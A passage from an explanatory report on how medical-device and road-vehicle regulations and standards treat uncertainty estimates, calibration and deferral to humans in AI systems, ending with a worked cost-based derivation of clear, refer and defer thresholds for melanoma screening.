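*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* has even less force than the draft guidance. The FDA states that the paper is not guidance, proposes no policy changes and does not address whether the agency has the legal authority to carry out the paper's ideas. According to the FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target*, the suggestions for assessing devices before sale appear to fit existing procedures, while those for controlling them after sale may require new powers.

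The FDA's discussion paper sorts software functions along two axes. According to the law firm Covington (2026), these are what the software does, from providing information to acting on its own, and the consequences of relying on an incorrect output. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low-risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high-risk, even though the software only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make the chest-pain advice less directive.

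The risk category would determine how much evidence a company needs. In the first stage, testers would run the finished product through some of ten groups of tests, one of which covers calibration, uncertainty and deferral to a clinician. According to Innolitics's summary, false confidence about contested or outdated medical information would count as a safety failure.

This goes further than the draft guidance on AI devices because it makes the system's handling of its own uncertainty something to test. It also treats excessive caution as a failure, so a chatbot could not pass by deferring whenever it had the slightest doubt. A system that sends every patient to the emergency department causes harm, and so can one that refuses questions it should answer.

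Companies would set the methods and pass marks before the tests. The graders, which could be AI systems, would have to be independent of both the company and the developer of the underlying model. Calibration will be harder to measure for a chatbot than for a classifier, because a chatbot may write that a rash is "probably" viral without giving a percentage to compare with the outcomes. Testers would have to ask for a number, or decide in advance how often "probably" should turn out to be right.

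The FDA also uses "uncertainty" in the paper to mean uncertainty about a device's overall benefits and risks, and asks whether to accept more of it before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this exchange, partly because studies before sale can bankrupt small companies. Innolitics has an interest in the answer because it sells its services to such companies. The exchange would leave the first patients relying on probabilities that fewer people had checked.

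The FDA had received more than 500 comments by the time the comment period closed in October, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The article describes competing views on the best approach. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes but wants the FDA to refine them. It warns that a poorly designed framework could delay patients' access to useful tools or discourage investment. The American Medical Association has called for risk-based oversight of generative AI. Taylor reports that the FDA also plans to draft guidance on generative AI during fiscal 2027.

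### Software outside the device rules

In 2016, the US Congress excluded some software that advises clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device, so the FDA does not review it before sale. Among other conditions, the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on those recommendations. A program that suggests diagnoses from a patient's notes and laboratory results might qualify, but software that analyses medical images or heart traces cannot.

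In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on this kind of clinical decision support. The guidance is the agency's non-binding interpretation of the exemption's conditions, which are set by law. It recommends giving clinicians the software's purpose and intended patients, the data it needs, and a plain-language account of how it works and what evidence supports it. It also recommends showing them relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected values.

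A note about a missing value is useful because the clinician can order the test. But software can qualify for the exemption under the guidance without giving a calibrated probability, and independent review cannot replace one. A doctor can check that the software used the right blood pressure and followed a sensible rule, but one patient's case is not enough to check calibration. For exempt software, the hospital may be the only organisation able to ask for evidence of calibration.

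### Duties in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which is binding and already applies to diagnostic software, requires diagnostic devices to be accurate, precise and stable enough for their intended purpose. It also requires manufacturers to state the limits of the devices' accuracy, which for a thermometer might be ±0.1 °C. The regulation does not specify how to state these limits for software that names a disease, so a manufacturer might give only the average sensitivity and specificity.

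The AI Act, a separate EU law from 2024, adds duties for high-risk AI systems. AI in a medical device is high-risk if the device needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale. Most diagnostic software does. Three articles of the Act are relevant to uncertainty:

| Article | What the provider must do | How an uncertainty estimate could help |
|---|---|---|
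| 13 | Make the system transparent enough for its users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. State its accuracy, the metrics, and known circumstances that may affect them | Show what a score means for a patient and when it becomes unreliable |
| 14 | Design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, resist relying on it too much, and disregard or override it | Show which results deserve a second look |
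| 15 | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. Declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions | Provide evidence of calibration, if the provider includes it among the metrics |

None of the three articles mentions calibration, confidence scores or uncertainty estimates. A provider could argue that Article 13 makes calibration necessary in practice, since a doctor cannot properly interpret a score of 0.8 without knowing whether it means an 80% probability. Another provider could display only "disease suspected", publish the average accuracy and argue that clear instructions are enough. The word "appropriate" is vague enough to support both arguments. The Act leaves further detail to technical standards and encourages the development of benchmarks for measuring accuracy.

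Article 14 also requires that the person in charge be able to act on a warning, not just see it. If software flags 40 doubtful scans in an hour and the only radiologist on duty has time for ten, oversight fails even though the software has reported its uncertainty. Among other duties under the Act, hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of its assessment under the Medical Device Regulation, so a manufacturer does not need a separate approval under each law. The manufacturer can also keep one set of technical documents for both. It could therefore use the same calibration study to support the clinical evidence required under the device rules and the information on accuracy required under the AI Act.

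The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The 2026 amendments postponed their start from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment, the new date is 2 December 2027. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed changing how the Act covers medical devices. Articles 13 to 15 would no longer apply to them directly, and the Commission could introduce similar requirements through the device rules instead. Manufacturers should therefore check the current text before planning around these dates.

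### Shared principles and risk management

In 2021, regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom agreed on ten guiding principles for good machine learning practice, and in 2025 an international forum of device regulators published its own version. The principles have no legal force. Under the 2021 principles, developers should consider uncertainty and variability in a device's inputs and outputs, but the text includes no method or target.

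Its seventh principle, which has more practical consequences, asks developers to focus on the performance of the human and the AI together. The FDA applies this principle in the draft guidance. For software that helps doctors interpret images, the main evidence typically comes from a reader study, which compares how well doctors perform with and without the device. A developer could test an uncertainty estimate the same way, by showing it to only one of two groups of radiologists. If both groups make the same errors, the estimate may have no effect on patients, even if it is well calibrated.

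ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, reduces them where necessary, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard is voluntary, but manufacturers often follow it to show compliance. The US FDA recognises it and recommends its use. In the EU, following the harmonised version gives a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers.

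An uncertainty estimate can be used in this process to reduce risk. Suppose software reads 1,000 chest X-rays, 50 of which show a collapsed lung, and misses five of those 50. If the estimate flags four of the five as doubtful and a radiologist catches all four, only the unflagged error remains, and one patient leaves with the wrong result instead of five.

ISO 14971 ranks the ways of reducing risk, with safer design first, then protective measures, then information for the user. Automatically sending doubtful X-rays to a radiologist is a protective measure. Printing "confidence: 62%" beside the result is only information, and someone still has to notice it and know what to do. The FDA similarly warns in its draft guidance that disclosing a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it.

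The manufacturer must also verify that each measure works and check whether it creates new risks. For an uncertainty estimate, the obvious new risk is that radiologists look less carefully at unflagged X-rays. In the example, this could make it even less likely that anyone finds the fifth collapsed lung. The test should therefore count errors in unflagged cases as well as those the flag catches.

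AAMI CR34971 is a companion document that applies ISO 14971 to AI. It keeps the same process and adds hazards that are typical of machine learning, such as biased or unrepresentative data, excessive trust by users, and systems that change as they learn. The FDA recommends that companies take it into account. Neither document sets an acceptable error rate or a standard for calibration. The manufacturer has to choose the limits and justify them. (A separate technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 25223, deals with uncertainty quantification in AI systems generally.)

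### Utah's prescribing pilot

A regulator can also manage uncertainty by having people check the AI's decisions. In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. This pilot is separate from the prescription-renewal pilot that LaRocco and colleagues asked clinicians about. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the state added two other pilots at the same time, one for refills and one for care plans in pelvic floor therapy.

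Nolla's system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, which limits the harm a mistake can do. According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, doctors review its work in three stages:

| Patients | What the doctor does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
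| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

The stages depend on how many patients the system has treated, not on its confidence estimate for each patient, so the safety argument is about average performance. If doctors find no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate of serious errors is still about 3%. After 500 prescriptions without a serious error, the limit falls to about 0.6%. Both figures assume that the doctors recognise every serious error and that later patients resemble the earlier ones.

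The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) is a binding contract that relaxes certain state rules for Nolla for twelve months, provided that the company follows an agreed safety protocol. The state does not endorse the technology, and federal law still applies. Nolla may not use its terms of service to exclude liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause. This gives the company a financial reason to find errors, whether or not its system can estimate its own uncertainty.

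Staged review is a reasonable way to begin for a low-risk treatment and a narrow list of drugs. Its main weakness comes after the 500th patient. If the system treated 1,000 people a week and doctors checked a random 50, they would have a 5% chance of checking any given error. Doctors could use a tested uncertainty estimate to find the prescriptions most likely to be wrong, but they would still need to check some at random to look for errors the estimate missed.

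## What road-vehicle and functional-safety standards ask for

Vehicle standards set out how a manufacturer should look for dangerous behaviour and how it should argue that little of it remains. The manufacturer decides whether its software needs uncertainty estimates and how good they must be. Laws on automated driving mostly concern the car's behaviour. For example, a car must detect when conditions go beyond those it was designed for, and then stop safely.

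### Faults, limits and safety cases

ISO 26262, the main international standard on functional safety in cars, covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. A company rates each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily someone could prevent it. The most demanding rating, level D, has a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. Software bugs are not random, so the standard sets no such target for software and instead requires careful development and testing.

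ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but meets a situation the design cannot handle. Engineers look for conditions that trigger such failures, such as low sun shining into a camera. They try to reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios and to show that few unknown ones remain. Uncertainty estimates can help them find triggering conditions. For example, if uncertainty is high in many cars at the same roundabout every morning, engineers have good reason to check whether low sun is the cause.

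ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI. Jama Software (2025), a vendor of tools for managing requirements, stresses that companies should apply it together with the other two and not on its own. Some invented failures show how the three divide the work:

| What goes wrong | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| A damaged memory chip deletes a cyclist from the list of detected objects | ISO 26262 |
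| A programming error turns a 40% probability of a pedestrian into 4% | ISO 26262 |
| The radar works as designed but cannot pick out a stationary car under a bridge | ISO 21448 |
| The detector saw few cargo bikes in training and takes one for a parked trailer | ISO 21448, as extended by ISO/PAS 8800 |
| The detector gives 99% to labels that are right 70% of the time | ISO 21448, as extended by ISO/PAS 8800 |

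An uncertainty estimate can therefore fail in two ways that need different evidence. Code review and hardware tests may find the 4% error, but they will not find the miscalibrated 99%, because every line of code works as intended.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case for an entire autonomous product. It prescribes no particular technology and sets no pass mark, but the company must have the safety case independently assessed. The company is also expected to track indicators of whether the claims in the safety case still hold. For example, a safety case might rely on 95% intervals for the distance to the car ahead. If only 88% of those intervals contain the true distance on the road, the claim of 95% coverage is false, even if no crash has occurred.

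All four documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. For instance, a carmaker can require a supplier to follow ISO 26262.

### Where uncertainty enters ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to AI in safety-related systems of mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It covers more than automated driving; ISO gives the example of an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance, which ISO 21448 would not cover.

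The document contains few hard limits because, according to its introduction, AI has too many uses in vehicles and changes too fast for ISO to set detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. Instead, it concentrates on how to build an assurance argument for each project. It also excludes hazard and risk analysis, because ISO treats that as part of the safety work on the whole vehicle under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

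Several of its headings are relevant to uncertainty estimates. The first four in the table below come from the published contents, and the last two come from the fuller contents of ISO's August 2024 draft.

| Heading | Type of text | Possible use of an uncertainty estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5.2, deriving refined safety requirements "to manage uncertainty" | Normative clause | Require the detector to mark a doubtful pedestrian as doubtful |
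| 9.5.5, metrics, measurements and thresholds | Normative clause | Set the largest acceptable gap between stated probability and observed frequency |
| 14.6.2, technical safety measures during operation | Normative clause | Slow the car when uncertainty rises |
| 14.7, field data collection | Normative clause | Choose which frames the car sends back to engineers |
| G.3.2, out-of-distribution data | Informative annex | Score how unfamiliar an input is |
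| G.4.4, confidence calibration and uncertainty quantification | Informative annex | Correct overconfident probabilities |

Clause 9.5.2 is the most prominent, but its title refers to uncertainty in general. A company unsure whether its camera can detect pedestrians in fog could estimate the uncertainty of each detection, but it could also collect more images of fog, add a radar, or prevent the car from driving in fog.

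The draft lists calibration as one of several measures to take during training, alongside adjusting the training settings and adding altered copies of images. The passage takes up at most about a page, while ISO lists the published document at 172 pages. Readers will need another source to choose a calibration method or decide how many test cases to collect.

Clause 14, on operation, may matter more in the long run. It includes periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument, collecting and assessing data from vehicles in use, and retraining and re-approving the model. These activities give a company a natural time to check whether probabilities calibrated before release are still calibrated.

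Cars cannot send back every frame for engineers to study. They should send the frames with high uncertainty, some frames chosen at random, and frames where another sensor contradicts the camera. Suppose the cars make 100 detection errors in a month and the uncertainty estimate flags 80 of them. If the cars sent only the flagged frames, engineers would learn nothing about the other 20 errors, which are probably the more dangerous ones.

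### What binds a company and what does not

In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. A company that claims to conform to ISO/PAS 8800 has to meet the requirements that apply to it, which are in clauses 7 to 15, according to Jama Software. Normative clauses can also contain explanations and examples, so not everything in them is compulsory. The passage on calibration, a list of common performance metrics and an example of an assurance argument are in the annexes (A to H), all of which ISO labels informative.

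Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, restates many of the "shall" requirements and applies them to a detector of stop signs. None of the requirements he restates mentions an uncertainty estimate, a confidence score or calibration. But several would apply to an estimate once a company had decided to rely on one:

| Requirement | What it could mean for an uncertainty estimate |
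|---|---|
| Report to the vehicle's developers if the AI meets its safety requirements in only part of its input space | If the probabilities are calibrated by day but not at night, tell the team that designs the car's behaviour |
| Define sufficient measures to reduce the risk from the AI's errors | The company may choose an uncertainty estimate, a second sensor or both |
| Support the effectiveness of the chosen measures with an argument | Show how many dangerous errors the estimate catches, and how many it misses |
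| Give each test case for an AI component pass/fail criteria | Decide before the test how much miscalibration is too much |
| Evaluate how differences between the development computer and the one in the car affect safety | Check the probabilities again on the car's own chip |
| Identify requirements that support safety measures during operation | Specify what the detector must output so that a monitor can slow the car in time |

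The fifth requirement is easy to overlook. Companies often compress a neural network, for example by storing its numbers with less precision, so that it runs fast enough in the car. Compression may change the network's probabilities while leaving the most likely label the same for almost every image. A company that repeats only its accuracy test on the car's chip could miss the change in probabilities.

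ISO/PAS 8800 also covers AI that serves as a safety mechanism. Many uncertainty estimates are themselves the output of a neural network. If the car brakes because such an estimate is high, the estimate has a safety function and needs its own safety requirements. It can also create a hazard, because an estimate that is high too often makes the car brake for no reason, and another vehicle may hit it from behind.

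So a manufacturer can conform to the requirements Hawkins restates without computing uncertainty estimates, if it can justify its other measures. If it does rely on uncertainty estimates, it has to justify them as well. The informative annex is a source of ideas, and an assessor could reasonably ask why a manufacturer ignored it, but not fail the manufacturer for that alone.

### The planned ISO 8800 series

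A PAS, or publicly available specification, is quicker to publish and more provisional than a full International Standard. ISO marked this one for revision on 10 February 2026, but the 2024 edition remains available.

ISO's catalogue lists *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026), a proposed second part on general requirements, as abandoned on 16 March. ISO had received a proposal for a full International Standard on the same subject on 3 March (ISO, 2026). The dates suggest that it dropped the provisional version in favour of the full one.

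On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two projects in the new series. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define terms and concepts. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements for any AI technology, which later parts can refine for specific methods such as machine learning. Detailed calibration requirements would fit better in one of those later parts than in Part 2. ISO standards commonly take two or three years from registration to publication, so a company designing a car now should not wait for this series.

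Another project might help sooner. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) describes a planned technical report, ISO/TR 25016, on which work began in June 2026. Technical reports do not set requirements, but worked examples would help companies that have so far had to interpret the specification themselves.

### Standards for every industry

IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, predates modern machine learning. ISO 26262 and several other industry standards derive from it. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, examines how to use AI in safety-related systems. The certification firm Nemko points out that, as a technical report, it offers guidance and imposes no obligations. BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems — Requirements* mentions that ISO/PAS 8800 drew on the technical report.

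The report sorts AI technologies by how far existing safety standards can cover them, and their uses by how directly the AI affects safety. The existing standards are enough for some simple AI technologies, but not for a neural network that detects pedestrians.

*Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), the identical Indian edition of an international report, warns that models can be wrong if the training data misses important cases. Repeated training on everyday cases can make this worse by drawing the model away from rare but real ones. The report also warns that a model that keeps changing undermines the tests on which its approval was based. The same applies to calibration, so a company that retrains a detector every month has to test its probabilities again each time.

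Two of the measures the report discusses are closely related to deferral. A detection mechanism can switch control from the AI to something else, and a supervision function can keep the system within safe limits. Suppose an AI planner plans to drive at 60 km/h past a school. A switch triggered by uncertainty would slow the car only if the planner's uncertainty was high. A supervisor with a fixed limit of 30 km/h near schools would slow it in any case, so it also protects against errors the planner makes when its uncertainty is low. But a supervisor can only enforce limits that somebody thought of in advance, so a careful design would use both.

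A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will turn this guidance into requirements. According to BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems — Requirements*, this is needed because the general safety standards do not comprehensively cover AI, which makes it hard for industries to adopt the technology. The series has three parts, on requirements, guidance and examples. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), companies should use the first part together with whichever functional-safety standard already applies to them, so it will not replace ISO 26262 for cars. The examples, in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* (2026), are a committee draft whose comment period closed in April 2026.

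### A specification for uncertainty itself

ISO/IEC TS 25223 is the only one of these international documents devoted to uncertainty quantification in AI. Its sponsors point out that existing standards lack detail, that training data often cannot represent everything a system will meet, and that good uncertainty estimates can support monitoring while the system is in use. BSI's notice says the document will contain requirements because the field needs "objectively verifiable criteria".

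A supplier can currently describe a detector as "uncertainty-aware", and no one can prove the claim wrong. A requirement to report calibration on a separate set of test cases, for example, would give the buyer something to check.

But the specification is at an early stage. ISO and IEC registered the project on 6 August 2024, and on 20 June 2026 the catalogue entry for the document BSI announced still listed it at that stage (20.00), which comes before a committee draft. BSI's proposal is now with the joint working group on functional safety and AI, which brings together AI specialists and safety engineers.

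Companies that want guidance now can use DIN SPEC 92005, the German specification on uncertainty quantification in machine learning. It runs to 46 pages and costs nothing, according to DIN. Its contents match the international plan so closely that it probably served as a model:

| Part | Plan for ISO/IEC TS 25223 | DIN SPEC 92005 |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 3 | Terminology | Terms and definitions |
| Clause 4 | Important aspects of uncertainty quantification | Sources of uncertainty, calibration |
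| Clause 5 | Selected applications | Runtime monitoring, out-of-distribution detection, combining sensors and others |
| Clause 6 | Approaches and their characteristics | Methods that work with any model, methods for particular models |
| Clause 7 | Guidance and requirements | Twelve topics, including calibration, overconfidence and integration into the system |
| Annexes A and B | Additional explanations | Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, measures of calibration |
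| Annex C | Use cases | Landing a drone, recognising traffic signs |

The German specification sensibly treats overconfidence separately from calibration. A detector that gives 70% confidence to labels that are right 90% of the time is as badly calibrated as one that gives 90% confidence to labels that are right 70% of the time. But underconfidence makes a car slow down too often, while overconfidence can make it hit someone.

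Its traffic-sign example uses an uncertainty wrapper, a program added around an existing model to estimate how likely the model is to be wrong under the current conditions. The wrapper might group test images by weather and light and count the errors in each group. If the model misread 8 of 400 signs in rain at dusk, the observed error rate would be 2%, but a cautious estimate would be the 95% upper confidence limit, about 3.6%. A wrapper suits a carmaker whose supplier will not reveal how a model works, because it needs only the model's outputs and some information about the surroundings.

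In Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005*, Michael Kläs, deputy chairman of the group that wrote the specification, calls it a major step but admits that he is biased. His institute developed uncertainty wrappers and offers advice on them. Still, the specification is the most practical of these documents for anyone writing requirements for an uncertainty estimate this year.

### What the law requires

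None of the main vehicle laws requires an automated car to attach an uncertainty estimate to each detection. They regulate what such an estimate might help the car to do:

| Rules | Main demands | Treatment of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The car must recognise the limits of its operational design domain and reach a safe stop when it cannot continue | Covers uncertainty in simulations used as evidence, with no requirement for individual detections |
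| UN Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping | The system must detect and compensate for conditions that shorten its sensors' range | Only its effects |
| Planned UN regulation on automated driving systems | A safety case, an audited safety management system, tests, and monitoring in use | Mainly its effects, and uncertainty in simulations |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The car must drive safely and legally without a human monitoring it | Only its effects |
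| US federal rules | Crash reports and recalls of unsafe vehicles, with no approval before sale | No requirement |

The EU regulation covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles, and the 2022 version applies to small production series. Its passages on simulation distinguish aleatory from epistemic uncertainty, almost the same terms machine-learning researchers use, but they concern how well the simulator represents reality. For example, a manufacturer might have to report how far off the simulated braking distance on a wet road could be, without having to report how sure the car is that an object is a child.

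The regulation also suggests an acceptance criterion of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though a manufacturer can justify a different one. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet meets this criterion, using only driving data, the fleet would have to drive about 30 million hours without a death. That would take a thousand cars, each driving ten hours a day, more than eight years. Manufacturers therefore also need other evidence, which could include tests of how often the uncertainty estimate misses a dangerous error.

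A self-driving car must recognise the limits of its operational design domain and also handle unexpected hazards within it. A rain sensor can detect a downpour, and a map can show that the car is about to leave its approved district, but neither would reveal a lorry lying on its side across the lane on a dry day, well inside the district. The car must still respond safely, but the regulation lets the manufacturer decide how.

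The EU's AI Act adds little for now, because its articles on transparency, human oversight and accuracy do not apply directly to vehicles that need type approval. The European Commission must take those articles into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

UN Regulation 157, which already applies in many countries, gives examples of how a system might respond to poor visibility, such as slowing down or handing control back to the driver. After asking the driver to take over, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins an emergency manoeuvre to stop. The uncertainty estimate or other warning therefore has to come early enough for the car to keep driving safely during those ten seconds, in which it would cover about 360 metres at 130 km/h.

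The planned UN regulation would cover much more than lane-keeping. The UN's forum for vehicle rules scheduled a June 2026 vote on it and on a parallel text for countries such as the United States and China that do not use the UN's approval system. A UN regulation takes at least six months after the vote to enter into force and binds only the countries that apply it, so manufacturers should check its status in each market.

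The UK Act leaves most technical detail to later regulations and to a government statement of safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. If the user doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must be able to deal with the situation safely. The Act also makes it an offence for a company to give the authorities false or misleading information relevant to safety. Claiming calibrated probabilities without having tested them would therefore carry legal and technical risk.

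In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, none of which tests whether an automated driving system perceives its surroundings correctly. The federal policy announced in April 2025 aims to remove unnecessary obstacles while keeping the duty to report crashes. That September, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) announced plans to adapt its standards on gear displays, windscreens and lights to driverless vehicles. Earlier that year it proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which independent assessors would examine companies' safety cases.

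Federal action on a perception error therefore usually comes after an accident. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had just struck. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over to reach a safe stop would have been reasonable if the software had been right about where the pedestrian was. After the accident, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software.

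## Turning a decision into a requirement on the estimate

Medical-device rules and vehicle standards leave manufacturers to decide how good an uncertainty estimate must be. A requirement such as "the model shall be well calibrated" is little use, because no test result would clearly violate it. Manufacturers can set a testable limit by starting from the decision the estimate will inform and working out how serious each mistake would be.

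### When to clear, refer or defer

Suppose software examines photographs of moles and estimates the probability p that a mole is a melanoma. It can clear the patient or refer them for a biopsy. Let C_FN be the cost of a missed melanoma (a false negative) and C_FP the cost of a needless biopsy (a false positive). "Cost" includes pain, worry and lost years of life as well as money. Clearing the patient has an expected cost of p × C_FN, and referring them has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. The software should therefore refer when

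p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP, which is the same as p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The referral threshold depends only on the ratio of C_FN to C_FP, so one can measure both in needless biopsies. If missing a melanoma is as bad as 19 needless biopsies, C_FP is 1 and C_FN is 19, and the software should refer a patient when the probability of melanoma is above 1/20, or 5%.

Now add the option to defer, which here means that a dermatologist looks at the photograph. Suppose this costs d = 0.25, a quarter as much as a needless biopsy, and that the dermatologist is always right. Chow's rule, which dates from 1970, is to choose whichever option has the lowest expected cost:

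| Probability of melanoma | Cost of clearing (19p) | Cost of referring (1 − p) | Cost of deferring | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.25 | Clear |
| 3% | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.25 | Defer |
| 50% | 9.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Defer |
| 80% | 15.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | Refer |

The software may clear a patient whose estimated probability of disease is below 0.25/19, or about 1.3%, and refer one whose probability is above 1 − 0.25, or 75%. It must defer in between. If the loss from deferral were greater than 0.95, deferring would never be worthwhile, and the software would go back to the single threshold of 5%.

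*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes the simpler version of Chow's rule, in which all errors are equally serious. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) covers the case where some errors are worse than others, which leads to two separate thresholds. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives a closely related rule for medicine, with one threshold for choosing between no treatment and a test, and another for choosing between a test and immediate treatment.

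Dermatologists' mistakes affect the upper threshold much more than the lower one. If the dermatologist misses 5% of melanomas, the expected loss from deferral is 0.25 + 1.95p. The lower threshold rises only from 1.3% to 1.4%, but the upper one falls from 75% to about 38%, because a biopsy would find the melanomas that the dermatologist misses. A hospital therefore needs to know how accurate its own dermatologists are before it can set the upper threshold.

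### What a wrong probability costs

Chow's rule depends on correct probabilities. Suppose the software gives a patient a 1% risk when similar patients have a 3% risk. It clears the patient at an expected cost of 0.57, when deferral would have cost 0.25. If the software instead says 3% when the true risk is 1%, it defers at a cost of 0.25, when clearing the patient would have had an expected cost of 0.19. The underestimate adds 0.32 to the expected cost and the overestimate adds 0.06, so with these costs, underestimating a risk near the lower threshold is about five times as bad as overestimating it. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probabilities contain significant errors.

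Many errors in the estimate don't change the decision, though. The software defers patients at both 20% and 60%, so confusing the two doesn't change who sees the dermatologist, although the wrong number may mislead the dermatologist. The requirement can therefore focus on the two thresholds.

Hoessly (2026) proves in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* that using a model is better than treating everyone exactly when the observed rate of disease among the patients it clears is below the decision threshold. The same reasoning works for deferral. The expected loss per patient is 19 times the melanoma rate for clearing a group and 0.25 for deferring it, so clearing is better than deferring only if fewer than 1.3% of the group have melanoma. Sending a group straight to biopsy is better than deferring only if more than 75% have it. A hospital can check both limits by counting the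 melanomas in each group.

The average risk for all cleared patients can be within the limit even when some of them are above it. Suppose the software clears 1,000 people, 900 with a risk of 0.1% and 100 with a risk of 3%. The average is about 0.4%, well within the limit, yet the hospital should have deferred those 100. The test should therefore also look separately at patients whose scores are just below the cut-off.

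Working out the limit also helps people check the costs they started with. If a hospital finds it intolerable to miss up to 13 melanomas in every 1,000 patients it clears, its figure of 19 was too low. A limit of 1 in 1,000, with the same cost of deferral, would mean that a missed melanoma is as bad as 250 needless biopsies.

### Who should set the costs

The body responsible for the patients, such as a hospital, screening programme or guideline committee, should set the costs with clinicians and patients rather than leave them to the developer alone. It should set them before seeing the test results, or it may be tempted to choose costs that make the product pass. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* similarly recommends discussing the threshold with clinical experts and patient focus groups, then choosing it before analysing a model's usefulness.

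One precedent is the cancer referral guideline from NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England. Its committee chose a 3% risk of cancer as the general threshold for urgent referral, after considering the clinical and financial costs. By the formula above, this threshold implies that a missed cancer is about 32 times as bad as a needless referral. *Incidence of ‘Low-Risk but Not No-Risk’ Features of Cancer* reports that lowering the threshold to 2% would make 8% more patients eligible, and lowering it to 1% would make 136% more eligible. Nicholson, Funston and colleagues (2025) ask, *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?*

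Patients' views are harder to turn into a number. Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, asked 1,018 British adults to choose between imaginary screening programmes. Their published coefficients imply that respondents on average considered one false negative about as bad as ten false positives. But the survey counted cancer deaths separately, so this ratio leaves out much of the harm of a missed cancer. The average also hides wide disagreement. About two-thirds of respondents strongly favoured screening even if it brought only harms, while roughly a quarter weighed benefits against harms.

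The burden of deferral varies between hospitals, because a dermatologist's time is more valuable where there are few dermatologists. *Beyond overall accuracy* describes a project in the Philippines that used AI to decide from chest X-rays who should have a molecular test for tuberculosis. Raising the AI's threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 increased the share of tests saved from 24.9% to 41.9%, and the share of cases missed from 4.4% to 10.0%. These are rough estimates, since most people with a negative AI result never had the molecular test.

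Developers often avoid the question of costs by using a statistical rule. One such rule maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, show what this can conceal. They simulated an AI system that clears some screening mammograms so that radiologists don't have to read them, using 114,229 past examinations:

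| Cut-off | Mammograms cleared | Cancers among them | Of these, cancers radiologists had caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (best Youden index) | 85,220 (75%) | 223 | 141 |
| 0.05 (aims to add no missed cancers overall) | 41,127 (36%) | 49 | 30 |

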